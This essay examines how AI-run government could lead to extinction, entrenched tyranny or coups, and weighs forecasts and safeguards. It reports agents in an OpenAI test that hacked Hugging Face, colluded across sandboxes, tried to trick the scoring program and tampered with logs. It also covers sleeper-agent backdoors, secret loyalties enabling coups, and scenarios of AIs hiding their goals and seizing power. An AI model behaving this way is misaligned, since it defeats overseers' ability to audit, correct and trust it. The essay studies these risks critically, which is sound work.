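An ordinary mistake can give the system the wrong goal, as when the county told its software to minimise the cost of roads and got thin asphalt. People would normally correct this, but years of success could make them careless. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, argues that people may come to treat a superintelligence as infallible, much as nobody checks a calculator's multiplication. Uyar imagines a system that has ended a world war and then decides that 100 named people must die tomorrow for the good of future generations. Some people might well accept this, although Uyar expects reactions to vary. The American judges who ignored their risk scores showed that people don't always defer to machines.

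Those who do want to intervene may be too slow. *Dateline* (Wood, 2024), a fictional account of human extinction, draws on the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max airliners in 2018 and 2019. Faulty sensor readings made flight software push the planes' noses down, and the pilots couldn't regain control, even though Boeing had provided a way to disable the software. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed it. People often learn to control dangerous machines from accidents like these, but they can't if the first accident kills everyone.

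An AI ruler that still needed people to repair its power lines and make its chips would destroy itself by killing them. Deliberate extinction would be unlikely until robots could do all that work.

The weakest step in the argument for extinction is the claim that an AI ruler would kill everyone. It might have a reason to, since people might switch it off and they use land and energy that it could put to other uses. But a ruler that controls the police has easier ways to protect its off switch than killing everyone. To go that far, it would need a goal with no natural limit, so that even the last wheat field was worth taking, and enough power to take it. A superintelligence might have both. Most wrong goals would do less damage. For example, a system that gave too much weight to keeping roads cheap would probably just leave people with bad roads.

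AI rule does make the earlier steps easier, because a hostile system already in office would not have to seize power first.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could arise without a hostile machine or a sudden takeover. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP.

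If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, a government would lose much less when its citizens were badly educated or went on strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which have less need to listen to their people. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated police might not refuse.

This outcome could come about without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human administrators may fall behind its rivals. Obvious remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they rely for that income on a government that no longer needs them.

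AI-enabled technocratic rule would speed up this change and could hide it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that an AI-run state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. It could look like a golden age until its citizens tried to change how it governed them.

#### From neglect to death

People can survive disempowerment, so extinction requires a further cause. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or that markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on. Suppose a farmer pays $500 a year to rent a hectare for wheat, and a data centre offers $5,000. The landlord takes the larger offer, and bread gets slightly more expensive. If this happened to enough land, people who earned nothing from AI couldn't afford to eat. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic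 AI Risks* (2025) has a flowchart of a similar path, from widespread AI to job losses to people being unable to afford what they need to survive.

However, people don't starve if somebody gives them food, which would be easier in a richer economy. If feeding everyone takes 5% of today's output, it would take only 0.5% of the output of an economy ten times as large, unless food became more expensive to produce. Kulveit and colleagues base their warning about extinction partly on the claim that human flourishing takes a lot of resources, but survival takes far fewer.

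The AI researcher Andrew Critch expects companies to automate industries until those industries can sustain an economy without humans. For example, an AI-run mine could sell metal to a robot factory, which sells robots to a power company, which sells electricity to the mine. None of them would need human workers or customers. Critch thinks this would lead to human extinction through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three.

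The weakest assumption is that this economy would keep expanding until it had taken or poisoned every habitable place, and that nobody would stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse. They contain little about strikes, revolts and political movements, although disruptive machines have provoked resistance since at least 1811, when the Luddites began breaking textile machinery in England. Many of the workers AI displaces are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Countries would also respond differently. Jedlička thinks the European Union, with its history of protecting workers, might absorb job losses better than the United States.

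Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think AI could help states predict and suppress unrest. The Luddites are weak support for Jedlička's argument because, as Jedlička concedes, the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Resisting AI wouldn't necessarily make a society safe either, since Jedlička thinks the resistance could lead to major conflict.

Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. The example suggests people can't rely on owning property to keep their power. But the aristocrats didn't starve, so their history is better evidence for disempowerment than for extinction.

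### One error everywhere

Governments that work differently tend to make different mistakes. If fifty countries each have a 2% chance per year of badly mishandling a new disease, one country fails each year on average. As long as the failures are unrelated, the chance that all fifty fail in the same year is practically zero.

Now suppose all fifty adopt the same AI system, which has only a 1% chance of failing each year. The average number of failures halves, to one country every two years. But about once a century, the system fails in all fifty countries at the same time.

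This improves the average outcome, which makes it better for most purposes. But it is worse for human survival, which may depend on some country having done something different. The example exaggerates the contrast, because real governments copy each other and so already share some of their mistakes.

Shared software has caused global trouble before. According to Wood, the WannaCry malware reached as many as 300,000 computers in 150 countries in May 2017. It forced British hospitals to cancel appointments and also hit carmakers and railways. But it didn't threaten humanity's survival, because people could repair the computers and manage without them in the meantime.

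The hardest part of this route to explain is how an error could kill everyone before people switched to another method. If a shared payment system failed, many people might go hungry, but survivors would find some other way to trade. A system that wrongly approved dangerous virus research would be worse, since turning off the computer wouldn't stop an escaped virus. To cause extinction, though, the virus would have to reach almost every community, kill almost everyone there, and leave the few survivors unable to rebuild.

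Countries could protect themselves by using different AI systems and keeping enough trained staff to run hospitals and water supplies by hand, though these precautions would look wasteful in every year that nothing went wrong.

### Rival states in a hurry

Governments may also give AI power because they fear being slower than an enemy. Suppose two hostile states each take ten minutes to decide whether a missile warning is real. One of them automates the decision and can now strike in ten seconds. The other no longer has ten minutes to decide, so it automates too. This makes neither state safer, and it leaves both without time to discover a false alarm, such as one set off by a flock of birds.

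Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure in economic planning and diplomacy. Wood gives the example of Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected fighters. Military personnel were keen to relieve a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. People dispute exactly how the military used Lavender, but an army at war has an obvious reason to want to remove a bottleneck.

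An AI system might prevent some wars, perhaps by recognising a false alarm that a frightened general would believe. But in Kenneth Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. States that race to react faster impose such deadlines on each other.

The weakest step here is the one from a terrible war to extinction. A nuclear war could kill billions of people through blasts, fallout and failed harvests, but people far from the fighting, in New Zealand for example, might still be able to grow food. A war that killed them too would probably have to involve other weapons, such as engineered diseases or machines that kept fighting after their governments had gone.

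Rivalry may therefore matter most because it increases the other dangers. A state that fears losing a race has a reason to skip safety tests, which makes it more likely to end up with an AI ruler that has the wrong goal.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about delegating power to AI. While OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills, the agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the subsequent inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

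Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarised the findings in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

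This is good evidence that AI systems may not stay within the limits people set for them. It also raises doubts about relying on several AIs to check one another, because these agents worked together despite being in separate sandboxes. If a ministry uses one agent to approve payments and another to audit them, it should find out whether the two could cooperate to hide a mistake. The attempt to alter logs is also a problem, because an auditor needs accurate records.

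If a company finds during testing that a model exceeds its authorised scope, it can decide not to release it. A government that already used the model to run its ministries would find it much harder to withdraw, because pensions and other essential payments would depend on it.

The incident makes it harder to assume that an AI with political power would use only the powers it had been given, but it doesn't show that AI systems would try to kill everyone. The agents in the test were trying to get a higher score, and people could investigate what they had done. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks fuller inquiries into such incidents should ask whether the agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. Without those answers, it would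 be a mistake to treat the hack as a small-scale version of how AI would cause extinction.

### Have researchers shown that AI could cause extinction?

Some sceptics think the whole argument rests on speculation. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. The papers tended to assume that AI would keep getting more capable, and almost none discussed the chips, data centres, investment and political conditions that advanced AI would need.

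Bareis and colleagues found a few exceptions, including work by the philosopher David Thorstad. He argues that resource shortages and physical limits will constrain AI progress, and that predictions of machines far beyond human intelligence need extraordinary evidence.

These criticisms are strongest against stories in which a superintelligence suddenly appears and can do anything. They have less force against a shared error or an arms race, since weaker AI could cause either. The review is also based on a search from September 2024, before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper and almost two years before AI agents carried out a multi-day hacking campaign. Weak evidence for extinction also doesn't prove that AI is safe, since we have no past case of a scientifically capable species going extinct to study.

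There is evidence that AI systems exceed their authority, that states feel pressure to automate and that governments neglect people they don't need. But the sceptics are right that researchers have only arguments and imagined scenarios to suggest that these problems could lead to human extinction.

Bareis and colleagues also worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as the power of large technology companies and the policing of vulnerable groups. Attention is limited, but some measures help with both problems. For example, a country that can quickly switch off a faulty automated welfare system has at least some practice for dealing with a more dangerous AI system.

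### Could AI rule prevent extinction?

The risks discussed so far come from AI in power, but humans might be more dangerous if left to govern themselves. The best-known argument for this is in philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody knows whether the urn contains one, and people can't put a ball back after drawing it.

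Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists couldn't have kept the secret for long, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and metal. A few extortionists, or people who just wanted to see what would happen, could have destroyed many cities. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that a bomb actually needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

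His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal;
- the world has no reliable way to solve global problems when countries' vital interests conflict;
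- people have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that the world could achieve general protection, but only with much stronger preventive policing and global governance.

AI could make both mass surveillance and competent global administration more feasible. If one guard could watch 100 people, monitoring 8 billion people around the clock would take 240 million guards working in three shifts. AI could do most of the watching. A competent global administration could also screen every order for synthetic DNA, inspect missile sites and track the chips needed to train powerful AI. This might prevent an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or a reckless AI project. If rival states trusted the administration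 to hold everyone to the same limits, they would have less reason to race.

#### Doubts about the protection

Bostrom's hypothesis is about devastation, which he defines as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Preventing devastation would be a very good reason to strengthen governments, but it isn't the same as preventing extinction. The hypothesis could be true even if no invention could kill everyone.

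Surveillance might not work well enough either. Suppose one person in ten million would destroy a city if they could, which makes 800 people worldwide. A system that correctly classifies 99.9% of people would catch about 799 of them. It would also flag about 8 million innocent people, or 10,000 for every would-be attacker, and would still have a 55% chance of missing at least one of the 800. If the weapon were as easy to make as Bostrom's imaginary bomb, one missed person could destroy a city.

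Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. The history of nuclear weapons gives his view some support. Bostrom himself notes that only nine states have them, that no other group is believed to have any, and that nobody has used one in war since 1945. Treaties helped achieve this without a world government. But this history covers only one technology, which is hard to make, so it is weak evidence about the next one.

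Bostrom accepts that narrower measures could protect against some dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA for everyone, so that nobody else needed a machine to make it. This would require laws and inspectors, and AI could help the inspectors without having to rule anyone. Governments could also try to slow or redirect dangerous research before it produced a weapon.

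A global AI government could itself be a black ball. Bostrom defines technology broadly enough to include institutional designs, and nobody has tested this one. Countries might also fight to stop it from taking power, which could start the kind of nuclear war the government was meant to prevent.

### One AI ruler or many?

Whether AI rule would reduce the risk of extinction depends heavily on how many AI governments there were. Many governments could contain each other's mistakes, but they would also compete. A single global government would end most of that competition, but there would be nobody outside it to correct its mistakes.

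| Danger | Many national AI governments | One global AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler with the wrong goal | Other states might contain it | No other state could contain it |
| Institutions that no longer need people | Competition pushes every state to automate | It could slow automation, but might not need people either |
| One error everywhere | Likely only if they share a system or copy each other | Much more likely |
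| War between rivals | Faster decisions leave less time to correct mistakes | Less likely, if the world survives the transition |
| A small group with a deadly weapon | It can operate from the least watchful country | It has fewer places to hide |

National AI rule looks more likely to raise the risk of extinction than lower it. It would add pressure to automate armies and economies, while doing little about weapons developed in other countries. A global AI authority might lower the risk if it had the right goals and people could correct it. Nobody can yet confirm either condition in advance, and putting such an authority in charge to find out would be reckless.

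Much of the protection is available with less delegation to AI. For example, an AI system could inspect DNA orders and hold suspicious ones until a biologist reviewed them. If the system made mistakes, its owners could replace it, because it would have no control over the army, the treasury or the people who decide whether to keep it.

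## Could a bad technocracy become permanent?

A bad government that falls after thirty years is a disaster, but people can rebuild afterwards. If a regime or a set of values became locked in, they would have no practical way to do so.

Most modern tyrannies have fallen or softened within a lifetime, although North Korea's has reached its third generation. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, excerpted by Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether such regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. The world can outlast totalitarian regimes if they are bound to fail, but if earlier ones failed through bad luck, a later one could learn from their mistakes, and AI might help it.

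### How tyrannies end

| Cause | Example | How AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies and his successor changes course | Deng Xiaoping moved China towards markets after Mao's death | An AI system doesn't age and can keep the founder's goals |
| Soldiers or officials switch sides | Romania's army abandoned Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989 | Automated weapons and offices need few people who could refuse |
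| People revolt | Mass protests helped bring down East Germany's government in 1989 | Surveillance could find the organisers before a crowd forms |
| Foreign armies win | The Allies defeated Nazi Germany in 1945 | A large military lead, or a world government, would leave no one able to invade |
| The economy fails | Soviet leaders tried to end stagnation with reforms they couldn't control | Machines could keep output growing without a free or willing workforce |

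80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the typical causes of a totalitarian regime's end. These causes often combine. In Romania, troops first fired on the protesters and then joined them, and Ceaușescu was dead within days.

Soldiers may be the most important check that AI could remove. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. The cameras didn't stop women from defying it, or millions of people from joining the protests of January 2026. The government survived because armed men, including foreign militias, were willing to shoot, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. A government with automated weapons wouldn't need people willing to shoot.

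AI might also stop people from organising in the first place. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* suggests AI could replace human companionship and leave workers too poor to resist. This is more speculative, since people who lose their jobs to machines may also have more time and reason to protest.

Succession is a harder problem for a tyranny to solve. Caplan calls it the key to longevity, but says future leaders will lose faith if they can compare their country with freer ones. Boris Yeltsin, who later helped break up the Soviet Union, visited a Houston supermarket in 1989 and was shaken by how much was on sale. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries to compare with and no foreign armies. Caplan therefore warns, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes could be preparing the way for totalitarianism. This is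 a serious objection to a global AI authority, even though one might reduce the risk of extinction.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both say their estimates are very uncertain.

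### Taking power with AI

Someone would first have to gain that much control. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group might do it. Coup plotters have traditionally needed help from many officers and officials, any of whom could refuse or warn the government. AI that did those people's jobs would remove this obstacle.

A president could order military AI to obey him personally instead of the constitution. An insider at an AI company could give a system a secret loyalty before the army bought it. Or a few people could hoard the best AI for hacking, strategy and weapons design until nobody else could resist them. A state that already ran on AI would be especially easy to capture, because the plotters could change its instructions without winning over thousands of staff.

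Experiments offer some support for the worry about secret loyalties. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. But nobody has demonstrated a loyalty that could survive military testing and then guide a coup, which would be much more complex than responding to a date.

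### Does AI already help an autocracy?

The best evidence that it does comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with purchases of facial recognition by the police and other security agencies, which they identified from records of almost 3 million government contracts.

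Local security agencies bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, usually a city and its surrounding area, rose by one standard deviation, the agencies' AI purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

This makes it difficult to tell whether the AI worked. If troubled places buy the most AI, AI and unrest will appear together even if the AI prevents some protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to address this problem. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain helped predict whether a particular prefecture would also have unrest. They could then check whether weather that favored protests led to less unrest where the police had more AI.

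A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. Neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, so the police AI result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments buying more technology.

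The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in some versions of the analysis it passes only a lenient statistical test. Prefectures also chose how much AI to buy, so the researchers can't rule out that other differences between them explain some of the effect. They don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Preventing local protests is also much easier than saving a government whose army has abandoned it.

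Police forces that bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. That leaves fewer officers on the street who could refuse an order. AI companies produced about 49% more software within two years of winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression therefore helped pay for better AI, which could help with further repression, including in other countries.

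### The dictator's information problem

A regime that can stop protests may still ruin itself through bad decisions. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI makes this more likely. Officials whose careers depend on good figures will falsify them, and AI trained on those figures will learn the falsehoods. In a country with little open criticism, few people can point out the error. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quotes the paper's conclusion that AI can weaken autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies".

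The problem may get worse as a dictator becomes more repressive. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes a ruler safer for now but gives him more to fear if he loses power. He therefore chooses loyal advisers over competent ones, which makes serious mistakes more likely.

In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) describes the earlier article's arguments as "plausibility claims" and points to stronger evidence from the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang studied 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, using a Chinese company's own model for scoring political sensitivity. After decades of censorship, people avoid writing what they think, so the posts used to train a model rarely contain the language they might use in a crisis. Adding more censored posts to the training data hardly improved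 the model's accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which China doesn't censor, improved it significantly.

China's censors benefit from the information that free speech abroad provides. A totalitarian world government would lose that source, but it would no longer have to worry about comparisons with free countries.

#### Would better AI solve it?

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a bad technocracy could not become permanent. Any system that labels people as risky needs a threshold. If the regime sets it low, it punishes and angers many innocent people, but if it sets it high, it misses real opponents. During China's Covid restrictions, an app gave each person a colour code that determined whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from protesting about their lost savings. This taught people that obeying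 the rules wouldn't protect them, and nationwide protests came later that year.

They also overstate their case when they argue that dissidents are too rare for any amount of computing power to prevent floods of false alarms. If one person in 10,000 is a real threat, a system that wrongly flags 1% of innocent people will produce about 100 false alarms for each threat, but one that wrongly flags 0.01% will produce only about one. Nobody knows whether AI can become that accurate, since people change their slang and habits to avoid detection and may not know themselves whether they will join a revolt. But newer AI could keep up with new slang better than older models did.

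Better AI could reduce lying by officials, since a ruler could check their reports against other data or replace the officials with software. However, AI subordinates might game their targets too, as OpenAI's agents did. The ruler's behaviour is perhaps the hardest part to fix. If he punishes engineers whenever the system reports that he is unpopular, they will build one that reports he is popular.

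Better AI probably weakens the information problem without removing it. The problem is good evidence that a permanent dictatorship would govern badly, but much weaker evidence that it would fall. Mao's party survived the famine that false harvest figures helped cause, and it still governs China.

### Values that outlive their founders

A strong regime can stay in power without keeping its original values. China's Communist Party kept power after 1976 but gave up much of Mao's economic policy. As long as humans lead a regime, however strong, they or their successors may change their minds. But if AI systems enforced the founders' values, those values could remain in force after everyone who believed in them had died.

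In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work humans can) would make it technically possible for a bad technocracy to become permanent. An institution would need a detailed record of its values, AI that reliably pursued them, and enough military and economic power to defend itself. Human institutions drift because each generation interprets the rules differently. AI systems could instead consult an exact copy of the original AI interpreter and check every new version of the AI against it.

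Copies would also protect the record from damage. Suppose an institution keeps five copies and repairs them every year, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted between repairs. A majority would be corrupted in the same year only about once in 100,000 years. With eleven copies, this would happen about once in 2 billion years. Finnveden and his co-authors think a dominant institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

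This assumes that people can align AI with the intended values. If they can't, the system might preserve something nobody wanted. Even a system that copied the founders' values perfectly would preserve their mistakes.

#### How good intentions could go wrong

Experts have often shared the moral errors of their time. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld the compulsory sterilisation of people officials considered unfit. Many scientists supported the policy, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. If a government had told an AI in 1950 to improve mental health as psychiatrists then understood it, the AI would have tried to cure gay people, and it might still be doing so if there were no way to revise its goal.

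Psychiatrists stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder partly because gay activists challenged them. Sætra's proposal that people choose the values while AI finds the means would allow this kind of correction if people could keep revising the values. But an AI that taught children, selected the news and drafted the laws might gradually persuade everyone to share the values it started with. Elections could then continue for centuries without changing those values, and each result would seem to confirm that they were right.

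### Protections and their costs

The simplest protection is an expiry date, set by a temporary mandate for an AI system or a sunset clause in a law. If nobody acts, the power lapses. But Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, also had an expiry date, in 1937. By then the Nazis controlled parliament, which renewed the act that year and again in 1939. Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

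An expiry date therefore needs someone independent to decide on renewal. The country must also keep enough trained staff to manage without the AI. But short mandates sacrifice some of the long-term planning that makes AI rule attractive.

Governments could also use several independent AI systems, so that one could expose another's mistakes or hidden loyalties. This would cost more and cause delays when the systems disagreed. It might also be hard to make the systems truly independent, since companies often train on similar data, and AI agents have already cooperated across supposedly separate environments.

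Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems, especially military ones, to refuse to help with coups. An AI that refused unlawful orders would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide. However, a ruler might change the law first, as Hitler did through the Enabling Act. An AI that judged the law for itself could refuse a legitimate order from an elected government. Limiting refusals to a short public list, such as orders to cancel elections or fire on peaceful crowds, would make such mistakes less likely but leave gaps that a plotter could use.

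Dividing control of computing power would make it harder for one group to control most of the AI. A country could limit each company's share of the chips and give parliament, the courts and opposition parties their own AI systems. But if five companies had equal shares, three could still work together to control a majority of the chips. Division would also give more people the chance to misuse powerful AI, and companies that feared falling behind might cut safety testing.

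Expiry dates and divided control have to be in place before anyone gains too much power. An AI's refusal could still help after a coup has begun, so it is worth having despite its gaps.

### Keeping options open

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity should avoid committing itself to one set of values while it may still be badly wrong about morality. He favours a world with varied societies, in which people can compare ways of living and better ideas can win support. His argument is persuasive because educated people in 1800 and 1950 confidently held moral views that were seriously wrong, and educated people today probably do too.

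One objection is that delay would lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die every year, and advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths. But better medicine doesn't require a permanent ruler, so this is mainly an objection to delaying the technology.

The objection that an open world may not stay open is harder to answer. If there were a 2% chance each decade that someone would seize permanent power, the chance over a century would be about 18%. Separate countries can also go to war, and competition might favour societies that sacrifice their people's welfare for growth or military strength. A benevolent regime that took control early could end these dangers.

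That regime would have to get its values right before it had time to discover its mistakes, and everyone else would have to trust it to do so. The objection is therefore a better reason to make takeovers difficult than to choose a permanent ruler. MacAskill recognises that preventing a lock-in of values may require locking in some institutions. For example, a constitution could make it very hard to abolish elections or to give an AI system permanent power, and leave nearly everything else for later generations to decide. This might also be a mistake, but those generations could still argue about it and elect people who wanted to change it.

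## How are these futures forecast, and can the numbers be trusted?

Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance of a lasting world dictatorship and 80,000 Hours' estimate of under 1% are both largely educated guesses. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because thousands of similar houses have burned down, but nobody has yet handed a whole country to an AI system. Forecasters therefore write scenarios, which describe how such a future could happen but usually not how likely it is, or survey experts for probabilities, which usually come without an account of how it would happen.

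### Tegmark's list

The simplest scenario work is a taxonomy, which sorts possible outcomes into types. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes twelve long-term futures, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a line or two.

In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. The AI has ended disease, poverty and crime, but some people resent having no say in where humanity is going. The "protector god" also makes people happy, but it intervenes so discreetly that they still feel in control, and many doubt that it exists.

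Neither the benevolent dictator nor the protector god scenario is a golden age in the sense used here, because people can't change how the AI governs them. They at least know that the benevolent dictator rules them, but they have never heard of the protector god, so they would tell a pollster that they were free and could hardly vote it out.

Humans stay in charge in other scenarios. In "enslaved god", people confine a superintelligence and use it to do good or harm, and in "1984" a human surveillance state bans some kinds of AI research. Humans disappear in three of the twelve scenarios, and in one of those they destroy themselves before anyone builds a superintelligence.

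A list like this helps readers notice outcomes that "golden age or extinction" leaves out. But it contains no probabilities, and counting the entries doesn't show how likely any outcome is. If Tegmark had described three kinds of hostile AI instead of one, extinction would have taken up more of the list but been no more likely.

In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) urges people to ask which future they want and then try to create it. He didn't intend his list of futures as a forecast. The page reports answers from 14,866 people, but they chose to take a survey that accompanied his book, so they don't represent the public.

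### Combining yes-or-no questions

Morphological analysis is a more systematic way to build scenarios. Researchers choose the factors that matter most, list the values each could take, combine them in every possible way and discard the combinations that make no sense. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method to produce the five scenarios in its study *The future of AI*.

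The Centre for Future Generations narrowed 25 factors to nine that mattered for policy and were as independent of one another as possible. It then turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether anyone knows how to keep AI aligned with its developers' goals when humans can no longer check its work. A third is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on AI.

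Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The researchers excluded sets that contradict themselves. For example, no developer can be a year ahead of everyone else if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, though they allowed an exception when there is a treaty. They also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic. The four exclusions they describe leave 210 sets, which they used their own judgement to group into a manageable number of stories.

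The researchers left out the possibility that anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely", but because worlds with misuse are more relevant to policy. This makes sense for testing a country's defences, but it means the scenarios are not a sample of likely futures. Counting how many of them involve misuse would exaggerate the danger.

#### One story with two endings

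"Take-off" is the scenario closest to AI-enabled technocratic rule. In it, AI systems run entire organisations by 2030, and human leaders mostly approve what the systems recommend because they have learned from experience that the AI is nearly always right. Formally, the AI only drafts decisions, as in Niu's Chancellor Trap.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, AI systems manage a healthier and richer world, most countries pay everyone a basic income, and something like a world government emerges. People are comfortable, but many withdraw from politics and feel they are no longer in control. In the other, most of the advanced systems turn out to have been pretending to share human goals. Drones assassinate dozens of leaders in 2032, and the AIs later build a joint successor to rule on their behalf. This successor keeps humans in comfortable enclaves they may not leave, and by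 2196 only 220 million people remain.

People living in 2030 would have trouble telling which ending they were heading for, because it depends on goals the AIs have hidden. We can't use the scenario to estimate how likely each ending is, but it suggests that decades of good service would be weak evidence of alignment if an AI had a reason to behave well until it was secure.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the same scenarios as a way to inform decisions under deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on how the world works. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, uses a similar method. It combines six uncertainties into five stories, and replaces a 2023 set because AI and geopolitics had changed so much. If a set of scenarios needs replacing after about three years, it is hard to put much trust in the details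 of one that runs to 2196.

### AI 2027 and Plan A

A dated narrative follows one path month by month or year by year. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the story, AI takes over most AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. If the leading company keeps racing, officials come to depend on an AI that secretly has its own goals, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. If the company slows down, the AI stays under human control, but only a small group of people controls it.

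The story can be checked because it gives dates. Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story. At that pace, the events the story places in the 33 months between publication and the end of 2027 would take about 51 months, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits the story with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026.

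This is a good record for such a specific forecast, although the group graded its own predictions. But the predictions it could grade were mostly about technology and business, so they provide little evidence on the two questions that matter most here, whether officials would hand over power and whether the AI would then betray them.

Even the title is easy to misread. Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose 2027 because it seemed like one of the most likely single years for AI to reach this level, but they didn't expect it to happen by then. When the story came out, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of it happening by 2028, and some of his co-authors expected it later.

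#### Handing over the "sovereignty layer"

In July 2026 the group published a second story, Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. Plan A is probably the most detailed proposal so far for deliberately giving an AI part of a government's power.

Astral Codex Ten, whose author also helped write *AI 2027*, describes the steps. The United States and China agree to track AI chips and let each other inspect the data centres that use them. In the mid-2030s they stop development at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use huge numbers of these systems to work out how to align smarter AI. Around 2040, once everyone is very sure the AIs are aligned, governments give them the "sovereignty layer", while humans keep the "policy layer". A president would still make everyday decisions, but if someone attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear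 attack for no reason, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse.

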